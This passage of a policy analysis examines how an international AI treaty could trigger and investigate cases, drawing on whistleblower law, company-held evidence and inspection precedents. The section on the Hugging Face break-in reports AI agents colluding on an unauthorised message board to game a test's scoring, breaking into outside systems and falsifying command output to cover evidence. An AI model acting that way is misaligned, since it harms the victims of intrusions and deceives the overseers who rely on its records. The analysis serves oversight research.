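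Developers of these models must also report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice that accompanies the Act sets specific deadlines. For example, an initial report is due within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Under Article 89, companies that build their own AI products on somebody else's model ("downstream providers") have a right to complain about the model's developer. The complaint must describe the facts, identify the rules at issue and explain why the company believes the developer broke them. These companies know the model well and may suffer if it is unsafe, but they may also depend on the developer for access or compete with it in other products.

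Article 90 of the EU AI Act lets a panel of independent scientists send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a developer has failed to declare a model with systemic risk. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, which helps when the scientists suspect a problem but have too little evidence.

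A downstream company can make a formal complaint under Article 89, and the panel can issue a formal warning under Article 90, but the Commission still decides whether to open a case. Members of the public have a weaker option, which is to complain to the national authorities that supervise AI products.

The Commission gained its main enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. By late 2026, the most visible route to an investigation was therefore disclosure by the developers themselves. No downstream complaint or panel alert was widely known to have led to one.

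The Act excludes some AI that a treaty might cover, including systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes and models developed solely for scientific research. A treaty that copied these exceptions would leave out the secret government projects that other states would fear most.

### What whistleblower laws protect

A right to report is of little use to employees who expect to be fired or imprisoned for using it. Existing laws offer some protection, but none was written to cover reports to an international AI agency.

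| Law | People protected | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company |
| US federal law | Depends on the subject, for example people who report securities violations | Depends on the subject, for example the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
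| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and some others | The employer, national authorities, EU bodies and, in some circumstances, the public |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It protects employees with safety roles who report that their company has broken the law's safety rules or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The largest developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. SB 53 does not protect a chip maintenance technician with no safety role, but the state's general whistleblower law would protect the technician for reporting a suspected crime to the government.

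Federal whistleblower law has more gaps because it covers particular subjects, such as fraud against investors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to cover people who report AI security flaws and dangers to the public. Federal law gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official in order to report a suspected crime. That immunity doesn't extend to disclosures to an inspector from an international agency, so an engineer who sent the agency a training log could be sued over trade secrets.

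The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026. Employees who report to an authority remain protected if they go public after it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can go public sooner if the danger is imminent. The Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025, which lets people answer follow-up questions while remaining anonymous.

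These laws do little for someone in another country. If a Californian company hires a local contractor to run its data centre in the Gulf, the contractor's staff would depend mainly on local law. The laws also give people little protection against the state. The EU directive does not cover classified information, and an American who gave classified files to an international agency could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act. China's criminal law allows life imprisonment for supplying state secrets to foreign organisations, and the death penalty in the most serious cases.

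In September 1992, as governments were completing the Chemical Weapons Convention, the chemist Vil Mirzayanov helped to expose secret Russian work on new nerve agents, the kind of programme the treaty would ban. Russia arrested him the next month and tried him for disclosing state secrets, then dropped the case in 1994. To prevent such prosecutions, an AI treaty could require members to exempt reports to the agency from their secrecy laws. Governments would resist this strongly, but they might accept an exemption limited to a few facts, such as a site's location and number of chips.

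### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

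The three dispute this and say that OpenAI put its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly.

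Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what the researchers disclosed and what OpenAI had authorised. But almost any useful report to an outsider contains confidential information, so an employer can nearly always say that it is punishing the breach of confidentiality and not the warning. SB 53 partly deals with this problem. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. However, the law does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports.

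An AI treaty could require its members to make it lawful to report to the agency, and to stop companies from enforcing confidentiality agreements against people who do. Employees should not have to tell their employer first, because a company that was hiding a training run could use the warning to delete the logs. Requiring them to tell their employer first makes sense only when managers may not know about the problem.

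### Asylum, anonymity and rewards

Some informants will be safe only abroad. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had directed Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and spoke to UN inspectors. Iraq then handed over a huge number of documents and admitted to much more work on biological and nuclear weapons than it had declared. Kamel returned to Iraq the following February, after receiving assurances of safety, and was killed within days.

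Relying on a defector can be dangerous. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence about mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States presented his story to the UN Security Council in February 2003 to help justify invading Iraq. He admitted in 2011 that he had invented the story.

Refugee law may not help an engineer who faces prosecution for leaking secrets, because it covers only persecution on particular grounds, such as political opinion. A treaty could require some members to offer temporary refuge while the agency checks the engineer's report. Permanent protection could then depend on whether the engineer had reasonable grounds for the report and faces danger at home. If it required proof of a violation, honest people with incomplete evidence would not come forward, and others would have a reason to exaggerate.

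Anonymity protects people who still live in the state they report, but it makes their reports harder to check. The Aarhus Convention's compliance committee rejects anonymous complaints but keeps a complainant's identity from the accused state if that person fears retaliation, so complainants have to trust the committee. An AI agency would hold more sensitive secrets than the Aarhus committee does, and intelligence services would try to obtain its list of sources. Even a report without a name could identify its author if only a few people knew the information in it.

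An anonymous channel would also attract false reports. A rival's intelligence service could pose as a worried engineer and include enough true details to seem credible. A government could force its own engineers to send the agency a false lead, or flood the channel with obvious fakes so that staff dismiss a real warning. Several reports from one site would be weak evidence if the same person or government could have written them all. The agency should therefore look for other evidence when it receives an anonymous report, and never open a case on the report alone.

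Rewards might persuade more people to report violations. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. An AI treaty would probably collect no fines, so its members would have to fund the rewards. The rewards might also have to be large. An engineer who would lose $3 million in company shares by reporting, and who thinks there is an even chance that the agency will confirm the report, would need a reward of $6 million to break even.

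A badly designed reward could make the violation worse. If the payment rose with the size of the training run, an employee might wait for the run to grow before reporting it. The agency could instead pay more for early reports, and pay only after it had confirmed the main facts from another source. Requiring confirmation would weaken the incentive to invent a story, though not remove it, because an invented story would seldom earn anything.

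### Should any of them hold the trigger?

Governments might refuse to join a treaty that let outsiders open cases. Paris Agreement negotiators did not consider letting campaign groups do so, and *State-to-State Procedures* quotes one negotiator as saying the idea was "completely unacceptable for many". Governments would have more reason to object under an AI treaty, because a case could end at the Security Council, while the consequences of a Paris case are very mild.

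*The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* bases the authority of compliance procedures on both the consent of states and fair, open procedure. A state that joins a treaty allowing the public to start cases has also consented to those cases, but it may withdraw that consent if it dislikes them. Belarus left the Aarhus Convention in 2022, after its resistance to a decision on its compliance led to a rare vote.

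The argument for letting developers, employees and the public start a case is that everyone else with that power may decline to use it. Governments seldom accuse one another, and an agency's director general may hold back a report. An employee who could only submit information might give the director general proof of a forbidden training run and never get a response.

A right to have a report examined would address much of this concern. The agency could have ten days to give an employee it can identify a confidential answer with reasons. If it dropped the report, the employee could ask a small panel of experts, independent of the accused government and the company, to review the evidence. The panel could then open a case by itself. MIRI's draft treaty has an article on protecting whistleblowers.

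Outside groups could have a limited power to start cases, modelled on that of the ILO's delegates. The treaty might let any five accredited scientific or professional bodies, each from a different country, open a case together. They would have to submit evidence, and the case would begin with a confidential request for an explanation. The governing board would still have to approve any inspection. One government would find it harder to control five such bodies than a single campaign group, although it could still give all five the same false document.

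Companies have less need for the power to start a case. A company that reports itself can give its records to the agency, whose staff can open a case. A company that accuses a rival should have the right to an examination of its accusation, but the power to start a case would let it choose when the rival faced an investigation.

The Aarhus rules also allowed a new member to opt out of public complaints for up to four years. A similar option might persuade more governments to join an AI treaty, but the governments most likely to use it would include those whose employees have no safe way to report a violation at home.

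## How can an agency act on evidence that companies hold?

Once a case under an AI treaty is open, most of the evidence the agency needs will be on company computers. The accused state may have seen little of it, and may not even know that one of its companies has done anything wrong.

### Who holds what

The table lists evidence that would help prove or disprove a forbidden training run or a break-in by AI agents. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, so anyone with a copy of them has the model.

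| Evidence | What it can show | Who holds it | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Whether an operator has enough chips for a forbidden run | Chip maker, data centre owner, governments that license exports | Partly, through sales and customs records |
| Power records | How hard a site worked, and for how long | Data centre operator, electricity supplier | Partly, through satellite images of heat and cooling equipment |
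| Network records | Whether chips worked together, or agents reached outside systems | Cloud provider, developer, victim of a break-in | Only the traffic that reaches a victim |
| Training logs | How much computation went into a model | Developer, sometimes the cloud provider | No |
| Model weights | What the model can do | Developer, cloud provider that stores them | No, but outsiders can test a released model |
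| Internal test results | What the developer knew about the model | Developer, sometimes an outside evaluator or a government | Only what the developer publishes |
| Staff messages | Whether people knew of a violation or hid it | Developer | Only if someone leaks them |

Although one training log can prove a violation, no single record can rule one out, because a company with clean logs at one site could have done the prohibited training at another. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two tasks: confirming that declared work is what the company says it is, and that no undeclared work is going on at known or hidden sites.

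An agency can act on companies' evidence more easily when several companies hold parts of it. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has power, network and billing records, and would have to join in any deception. Outsiders hold far fewer records if the developer owns its data centres.

### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face detected the July 2026 intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff used AI tools to rebuild the timeline from the company's own logs, SecurityBrief UK reported. They established that AI agents were responsible and which credentials the agents had touched. However, they could not determine which model had powered the agents, or whether it was an open model that anyone could download, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

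The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. The company found evidence against its own agents the next day and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

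A duty to report violations would have achieved nothing in that first week, because OpenAI did not know it had anything to report, even though the evidence that identified the culprit was in its systems.

OpenAI then let three outside investigators spend six days at its offices. Two were from METR and one, Ryan Greenblatt, was from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their work. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what agents had done, including their written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a security test, and 700 of them had joined the attack.

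The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had been trying to get the test's solutions. The investigators found that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test was scored, so they could trick the scoring system. Hugging Face's logs could not have shown the agents' reasons, because they recorded only actions.

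Some agents tried to falsify the evidence. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent deliberately made a command appear to produce a false result. The examples the investigators saw were easy to spot, and they found no case in which an agent had succeeded in changing the original records. Even so, an AI agency would have to consider whether a company's AI, as well as the company itself, had tampered with the logs.

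OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the quality of the company's own inquiry. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted. To read the transcripts, they relied heavily on OpenAI's models, including one that had taken part in the attack.

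They could therefore explain what the agents did during one week, and largely why, but they could not say whether OpenAI should have prevented it. A governing board would want to know that before blaming a state for poor supervision.

### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

METR read the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, but saw no other evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. However, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring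 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had a reasonable motive for leaving out details of weaknesses in its monitoring, since a person or a future model could exploit them. But a government that read only the public report would have overestimated the company's safeguards. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither.

METR's access has since improved. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic said in October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team has, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. In November, after seeing extensive private data, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible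 that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted evidence, and it included a table of what it could and could not discuss.

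A treaty agency could use the same method for confidential review. Its staff would see the evidence in full and tell the governing board which conclusions rested on evidence the board could not see. The board would have to trust the staff, as the IAEA's Board sometimes does with secret intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are competitors, but they all accepted a common reviewer in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They took part voluntarily, however, and a company under suspicion might refuse.

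Full access would not always give a clear answer either. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Keeping records and declaring them

Reviewers can read only what a company has kept, so requiring companies to keep records is an easy first step. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computation used in training and to give the Commission this documentation on request. A treaty could require large operators to keep training logs, job records, power data and the model itself for five years. The Decoder reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's inquiry.

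A company could send the agency a *hash* of its logs every week to make later tampering detectable. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the code, and nobody can work out the file's contents from the code. The agency would therefore learn nothing about the logs when it received the hash, but if a case opened, it could use the hash to check that the company had handed over the original logs. The hash could not show that the logs were true when the company wrote them.

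A company may also fail to find the evidence in its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts, which the company noticed in August only while assembling records to share with METR. The request for records thus led the company to discover a fourth break-in, from January, before METR had to investigate anything.

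Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had its Claude model review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It found no further incident of similar severity. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to finish. An agency would need AI to search records on that scale, preferably a model from a company not under investigation.

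Regular declarations would help the agency decide where to look. The treaty would have to define their contents closely, because companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify, as Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case, was writing in a personal capacity. Chip counts and computation totals are much easier to standardise than a claim that a model is safe.

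The agency could compare a declaration with another company's records. Suppose a chip maker reports selling 60,000 chips to an operator that declares only 50,000. At the speed and workload assumed in the earlier example, the undeclared 10,000 would need about 290 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the agency would have time to ask about them.

Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a developer could spread one training run across many sites. They also think inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres, perhaps with only 5,000 chips, because a run could be split among them.

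### Confirming a job without revealing it

Inspectors cannot tell from a chip count what the chips have been used for. Under "compute accounting", an operator keeps a register of the work its chips have done, and inspectors confirm as much of it as they can. The operator then has to show that the chip time inspectors could not confirm is too little for a forbidden run.

The 58-day run on 50,000 chips in the earlier example takes about 69 million chip-hours at 40 per cent of capacity. The same computation would take only 46 million at 60 per cent and 28 million at full capacity. The site has 108 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. If inspectors confirm 60 million, the remaining 48 million would be too few for a violation at 40 per cent of capacity but enough at 60 per cent. To rule out a violation at any efficiency, inspectors would have to confirm just over 80 million chip-hours, about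 three-quarters of the total. They would also have to add up the unconfirmed time at every site the developer could use.

Inspectors could confirm a job by re-running segments of it and comparing the results. If a tenth of the declared segments are false, a random sample of 30 will include at least one false segment 96 per cent of the time. If only one in a hundred is false, the chance falls to 26 per cent. The re-run needs the company's code and data, so it would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart called "a tall order".

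Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check a declared job. Security features inside the chips could record traces of their activity for confidential analysis. Network taps, which are devices on the connections between chips, could check whether the data passing through fits the declared job. Sensors could measure power use, which inspectors would compare with the amount of work declared. Taps and sensors could be fitted to existing chips, but using the security features might require replacing insecure chips. In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that a state could probably get around all three methods until engineers made substantial progress.

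Scher and Thiergart also thought most methods needed years of research, though they expected engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant device in less than two years. They saw promise in a simpler measure, which would limit how fast data can move in and out of a group of chips. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but could not efficiently join chips outside the group in a large training run. The limit needs only minor changes to existing technology, but inspectors would need physical access to make sure nobody removed it.

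The methods available now rely on people. Inspectors can visit data centres, count chips, install cameras, interview staff and receive confidential reports. Scher and Thiergart stressed that such access can often make up for missing technology. A treaty signed in the next few years would therefore need more access to companies than a later one might.

### Interviews and refusals

Governments have used interviews in earlier inspections, but Baker and colleagues were unsure how well interviews would work for AI, because accomplices may lie convincingly. They also warned that governments could abuse any improved lie-detection technology. Interviews would probably be most useful for finding other evidence. For example, an engineer can say which chips trained a model and who approved the run, and inspectors can check both answers against the logs. OpenAI helped arrange the METR investigators'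 conversations with its staff. A treaty agency should choose whom to interview and speak to them without a manager present.

A company or its government may refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could establish a presumption that a state that refuses has broken the underlying rule, or could make the refusal itself a procedural violation. The second option is safer because innocent companies may also refuse in order to protect their secrets.

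Suppose a company has a 5 per cent chance of being in violation, and that violators would refuse access 90 per cent of the time and innocent companies 30 per cent. A refusal raises the chance of a violation to about 14 per cent. If the agency instead offers a confidential review that only 5 per cent of innocent companies would refuse, and violators refuse as often as before, a refusal raises it to about 49 per cent. That would justify escalating the case, but not concluding that the company had carried out a forbidden run.

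The treaty could require the company to preserve its records within 24 hours of a request and give its government ten days to arrange a confidential review or offer other evidence that answered the same question. If the government did neither, the director general would have to report the refusal to the board, which could act on it as the IAEA's Board can under paragraph 19.

### When the home state cannot or will not help

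The agency's request would go to a government, which might lack the legal power to make a company comply. Under the 1998 American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, officials need a warrant if the owner of a site refuses to let inspectors in. An AI treaty should therefore require each country, before it joins, to pass laws that let it order companies to preserve records and hand them over.

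Governments may limit inspections. The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and the Senate approved the convention on condition that no samples leave the country for analysis. If a similar condition applied to training logs, foreign inspectors could not take the logs to a data centre they trusted.

A government may depend on an AI company for military systems, or may have secretly ordered the forbidden training run itself. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether the company or the government is behind a refusal to hand over evidence, so the treaty should hold the state responsible in either case. The board could still give more time to a government that is fighting the company in court than to one that has not tried to make it comply.

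Other governments may be able to supply some of the evidence. If a Californian company trains a model on rented chips in the Gulf, the United States has authority over the developer, and the host country has authority over the building and its electricity supplier. The treaty could oblige both governments to produce the records they can obtain. This would not help if a company used domestically made chips in its own data centre at home.

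### Starting a case without the evidence

On 16 July no government could have filed an ordinary complaint about the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody knew which state to accuse. A treaty could let a government complain about an event without naming the state responsible. Every member would then have to make its large developers search their records for contact with the victim's systems, and report the results within, say, three days. OpenAI found the evidence within about a day of its internal alert, although a search that began without an alert could take longer.

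A secret training run has no victim who could share logs, so a state that suspected one might have only satellite images and data on chip sales. The treaty should therefore require only reasonable grounds for a complaint and leave proof to the investigation. If the agency's own staff opened the case, they would face the same problem as the METR investigators whenever a company decided which records they saw. They should be able to report that the records were too limited to support a conclusion, without alleging a violation.

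Automatic thresholds would be especially vulnerable to poor data. METR's doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold suggest that a trigger based on a developer's own assessment could fail even if the developer was honest. The treaty could instead require a case to be opened when an independent reviewer thought it plausible that a model had crossed the threshold, but the trigger would then depend on the reviewer's judgment and no longer be fully automatic.

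Employees are more useful to investigators when a company controls the evidence, because they know which records to ask for. A company with something to hide could give investigators complete records for the wrong week. An employee could tell investigators the right date without copying any confidential files.

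## How can the procedure resist accusations made for commercial gain?

The more evidence an agency can demand from a company, the more a competitor may gain from having that company investigated. A government could file a complaint against a rival country's leading AI developer even if it thought a violation was unlikely, because the case would damage the developer before any ruling.

If the treaty made the accused company stop training while inspectors worked, its next model would come out late. Inspectors would see how the company trains its models, and some of that knowledge could reach competitors. Customers who need a supplier for several years might avoid one that could soon lose access to chips. Officials who wanted tighter export controls on the accused country could cite the open case, even if inspectors later found no violation.

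The company that gains from an accusation usually does not file it; its government does. A developer would gain sales while its government dealt with the diplomatic quarrel, so the developer has reason to press officials to complain, perhaps with true but carefully selected information. The officials may sincerely believe what they are told.

An accusation made for commercial gain can still be true. Exporters who report illegal tariffs also stand to profit, and trade treaties depend on their complaints. An AI treaty has to discourage unfounded complaints without deterring competitors from making well-founded ones.

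### The copying dispute of 2026

*Distillation* means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models this way. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the six companies had made millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and had used a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", to get around regional restrictions and hide where the requests came from.

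The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique but objected to the scale, the evasion and the extraction of restricted capabilities. Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors. It could fall under a treaty if a cap on training computation counted the stronger model's computation towards the total for the model that learned from it.

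China had already answered a similar accusation in July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said the American claims lacked evidence and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. Its September reply, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), went further, accusing Washington of tying the interests of certain companies to national security and of pursuing a monopoly under the pretext of stopping distillation. The ministry offered talks but promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

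Chen and Li (2026) overstated their objection in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, when they wrote that the agencies had provided no evidence. The agencies named the models and gave approximate dates, but they did not publish request logs that an outsider could check. They also listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, which looks wrong because Anthropic did not release it until September 2025. This may be only a drafting error, but a neutral reviewer would have asked about it.

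Other evidence supports part of the accusation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one published project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used answers from OpenAI's o1 to build 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. Such papers show that the practice is common and often open, but not that the six companies used transfer stations or how much American models contributed to theirs. A US official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between the two countries' models had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one of several factors.

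Settling the dispute would require records from both countries. American companies' logs could show suspicious accounts, but only the Chinese companies' training data could show whether the answers were used for training. Under a treaty, the accuser's companies might therefore have to hand over records too, which could discourage weak complaints.

The American agencies had security and commercial reasons that are hard to separate. Chen and Li quote them as arguing that distillation would improve military and cyberattack capabilities that China could use against the United States. The agencies also warned of a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", which has both military and commercial value. American companies have since benefited from their own defences against copying. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported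 that Z.AI did not release its next flagship model in November as planned, partly because those defences had improved. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts that access. No evidence has emerged that the September accusation caused the rule, but the delays show how much a competitor could gain from such restrictions.

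American businesses' interests differed. In July, nearly 200 startups urged the Trump administration not to cut off Chinese models that anyone can download, warning that a ban would leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). Nvidia, Palantir and Meta also warned against "premature restrictions" on downloadable models (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Chinese officials also had commercial interests. Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for Chinese manufacturers, and Chen and Li reported that four of the world's five most-used models in early September were Chinese.

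The agency has to judge complaints on their evidence and reduce what companies can gain from the proceeding itself. It could not sensibly reject complaints from every government with a commercial interest, because the United States and China are the states most able to detect a secret training run, and each has companies that would profit from an accusation against the other.

### What chemical companies obtained

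The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar fear in the 1980s, because inspectors looking for weapons would have to enter ordinary chemical plants. Governments consulted the industry early and ran trial inspections at working plants. In September 1989 Australia hosted a conference in Canberra where officials and chemical companies discussed the proposed ban.

In 1997, the main American trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, urged the Senate to approve the convention. It had a commercial reason to do so, since the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members. The association estimated that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports.

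Companies got *managed access* in return for opening their plants. These rules let the inspected side shield secrets irrelevant to the question under inspection. During a challenge inspection, a plant's staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to whether particular chemicals are present. They can also ask inspectors to choose some of the buildings to enter instead of entering them all. A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

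The convention also regulates how the agency handles the information it obtains. Under OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the agency must notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities in that state. Inspectors may collect only the minimum information they need from a site, and colleagues may see it only if their work requires it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. OPCW's *Recommendations for Procedures to Be Followed in Case of Breaches* (2019) covers leaks, and a Confidentiality Commission can settle disputes about them.

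Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the U.S. State Department's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, requires states to refrain from unfounded requests. The Executive Council can vote to stop an inspection before it happens. Afterwards, the Council must consider whether the accuser abused its right to request one and, if so, whether it should bear any of the cost. The article provides no compensation for the inspected company. Even the full cost of an inspection would probably be small compared with the value of delaying a rival's flagship model by six months. Nobody knows how strictly the Council would apply the clause, because no state has requested a challenge inspection.

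These rules would need changes for AI. A chemist can test a sample for a nerve agent without learning how the plant makes its other products. With AI, the training logs and the model are both the evidence and the most valuable secrets, so logging off the computers could leave inspectors with almost nothing to inspect. Inspectors would need a way to run agreed queries on the computers without seeing other data, such as the confidential review and re-runs that AI researchers have proposed.

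The timetable would also be a problem, because a state can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors reach its point of entry before letting them inside the site's perimeter. Inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles during that time, but a company could copy a model out through a network cable and delete the original.

### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

A proposed inspection system for biological weapons was never adopted, even though it included managed access. From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations from certain laboratories and factories, visits to them and investigations of suspected violations. The draft included confidentiality rules and required inspectors to be as unintrusive as possible. The American drug industry still opposed routine visits because it feared that inspectors would learn about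 new products and production methods.

On 25 July 2001 the US ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the negotiators that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He argued that it would do little to catch violators and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Other governments did not go ahead without the United States, and the negotiations collapsed.

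It is hard to say how much concern about business secrets contributed. US officials also worried that the protocol would weaken export controls, and about six weeks after Mahley's speech *The New York Times* revealed secret American research on defences against biological weapons. Visits might have exposed some of that research.

Mahley's two main complaints were hard to resolve together, because giving companies more power to hide things would have protected their secrets but made inspections less likely to find a weapons programme. The US government concluded that the remaining benefit did not justify the remaining risk. AI negotiators could end up in the same position if they keep adding protections without checking what inspectors can still find out. Trial inspections at a few data centres would give them some evidence before they agreed on the treaty text. In each trial, one side would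 try to hide a training run and the other would try to detect it without taking secrets.

### When would a state file a complaint?

A simple model can show how commercial gain changes a state's decision. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. A state believes with probability *p* that a violation has occurred. It gains *V* if the case proves the violation and *B* from the proceeding itself, whatever the outcome. It pays *c* to file and a further *F* if the complaint fails. The state files when

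*pV* + *B* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*F*,

or equivalently when *p* is greater than (*c* + *F* − *B*)/(*V* + *F*). The table sets *V* at 100 and *c* at 5.

| Gain from the proceeding (*B*) | Cost of a failed complaint (*F*) | The state files if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 21% |
| 30 | 20 | Files even at 0% |
| 30 | 60 | 22% |
| 0 | 60 | 41% |
| 10 | 20 | 12.5% |
| −30 | 20 | 46% |

A state that has no commercial gain at stake and faces a modest loss if its complaint fails will file when it thinks a violation is more than about 21 per cent likely. With a commercial gain of 30, it will file even against a rival it knows to be innocent. Other governments then learn nothing from the complaint, because the state would have filed it whether or not the rival had broken the treaty.

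Raising the loss from a failed complaint to 60 brings the threshold back to about 22 per cent for the state with a commercial motive. But a state that gains nothing from the proceeding now waits until it is 41 per cent sure. If it had satellite images that made a violation 30 per cent likely, it would no longer complain, as it would have under the old rule.

Removing the gain therefore deters fewer honest complaints than punishing failure does. It would also let the treaty lower *F*, making honest complaints easier to bring. In the earlier example that weighed the two kinds of error, a case was worth opening at a probability of 10 per cent. A state without a commercial motive would file at that probability only if *F* fell to about 5.6. Any state that gained more than about 11 from the proceeding would then file even at *p* = 0, so the treaty could set *F* that low only if a case were worth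 very little to a competitor.

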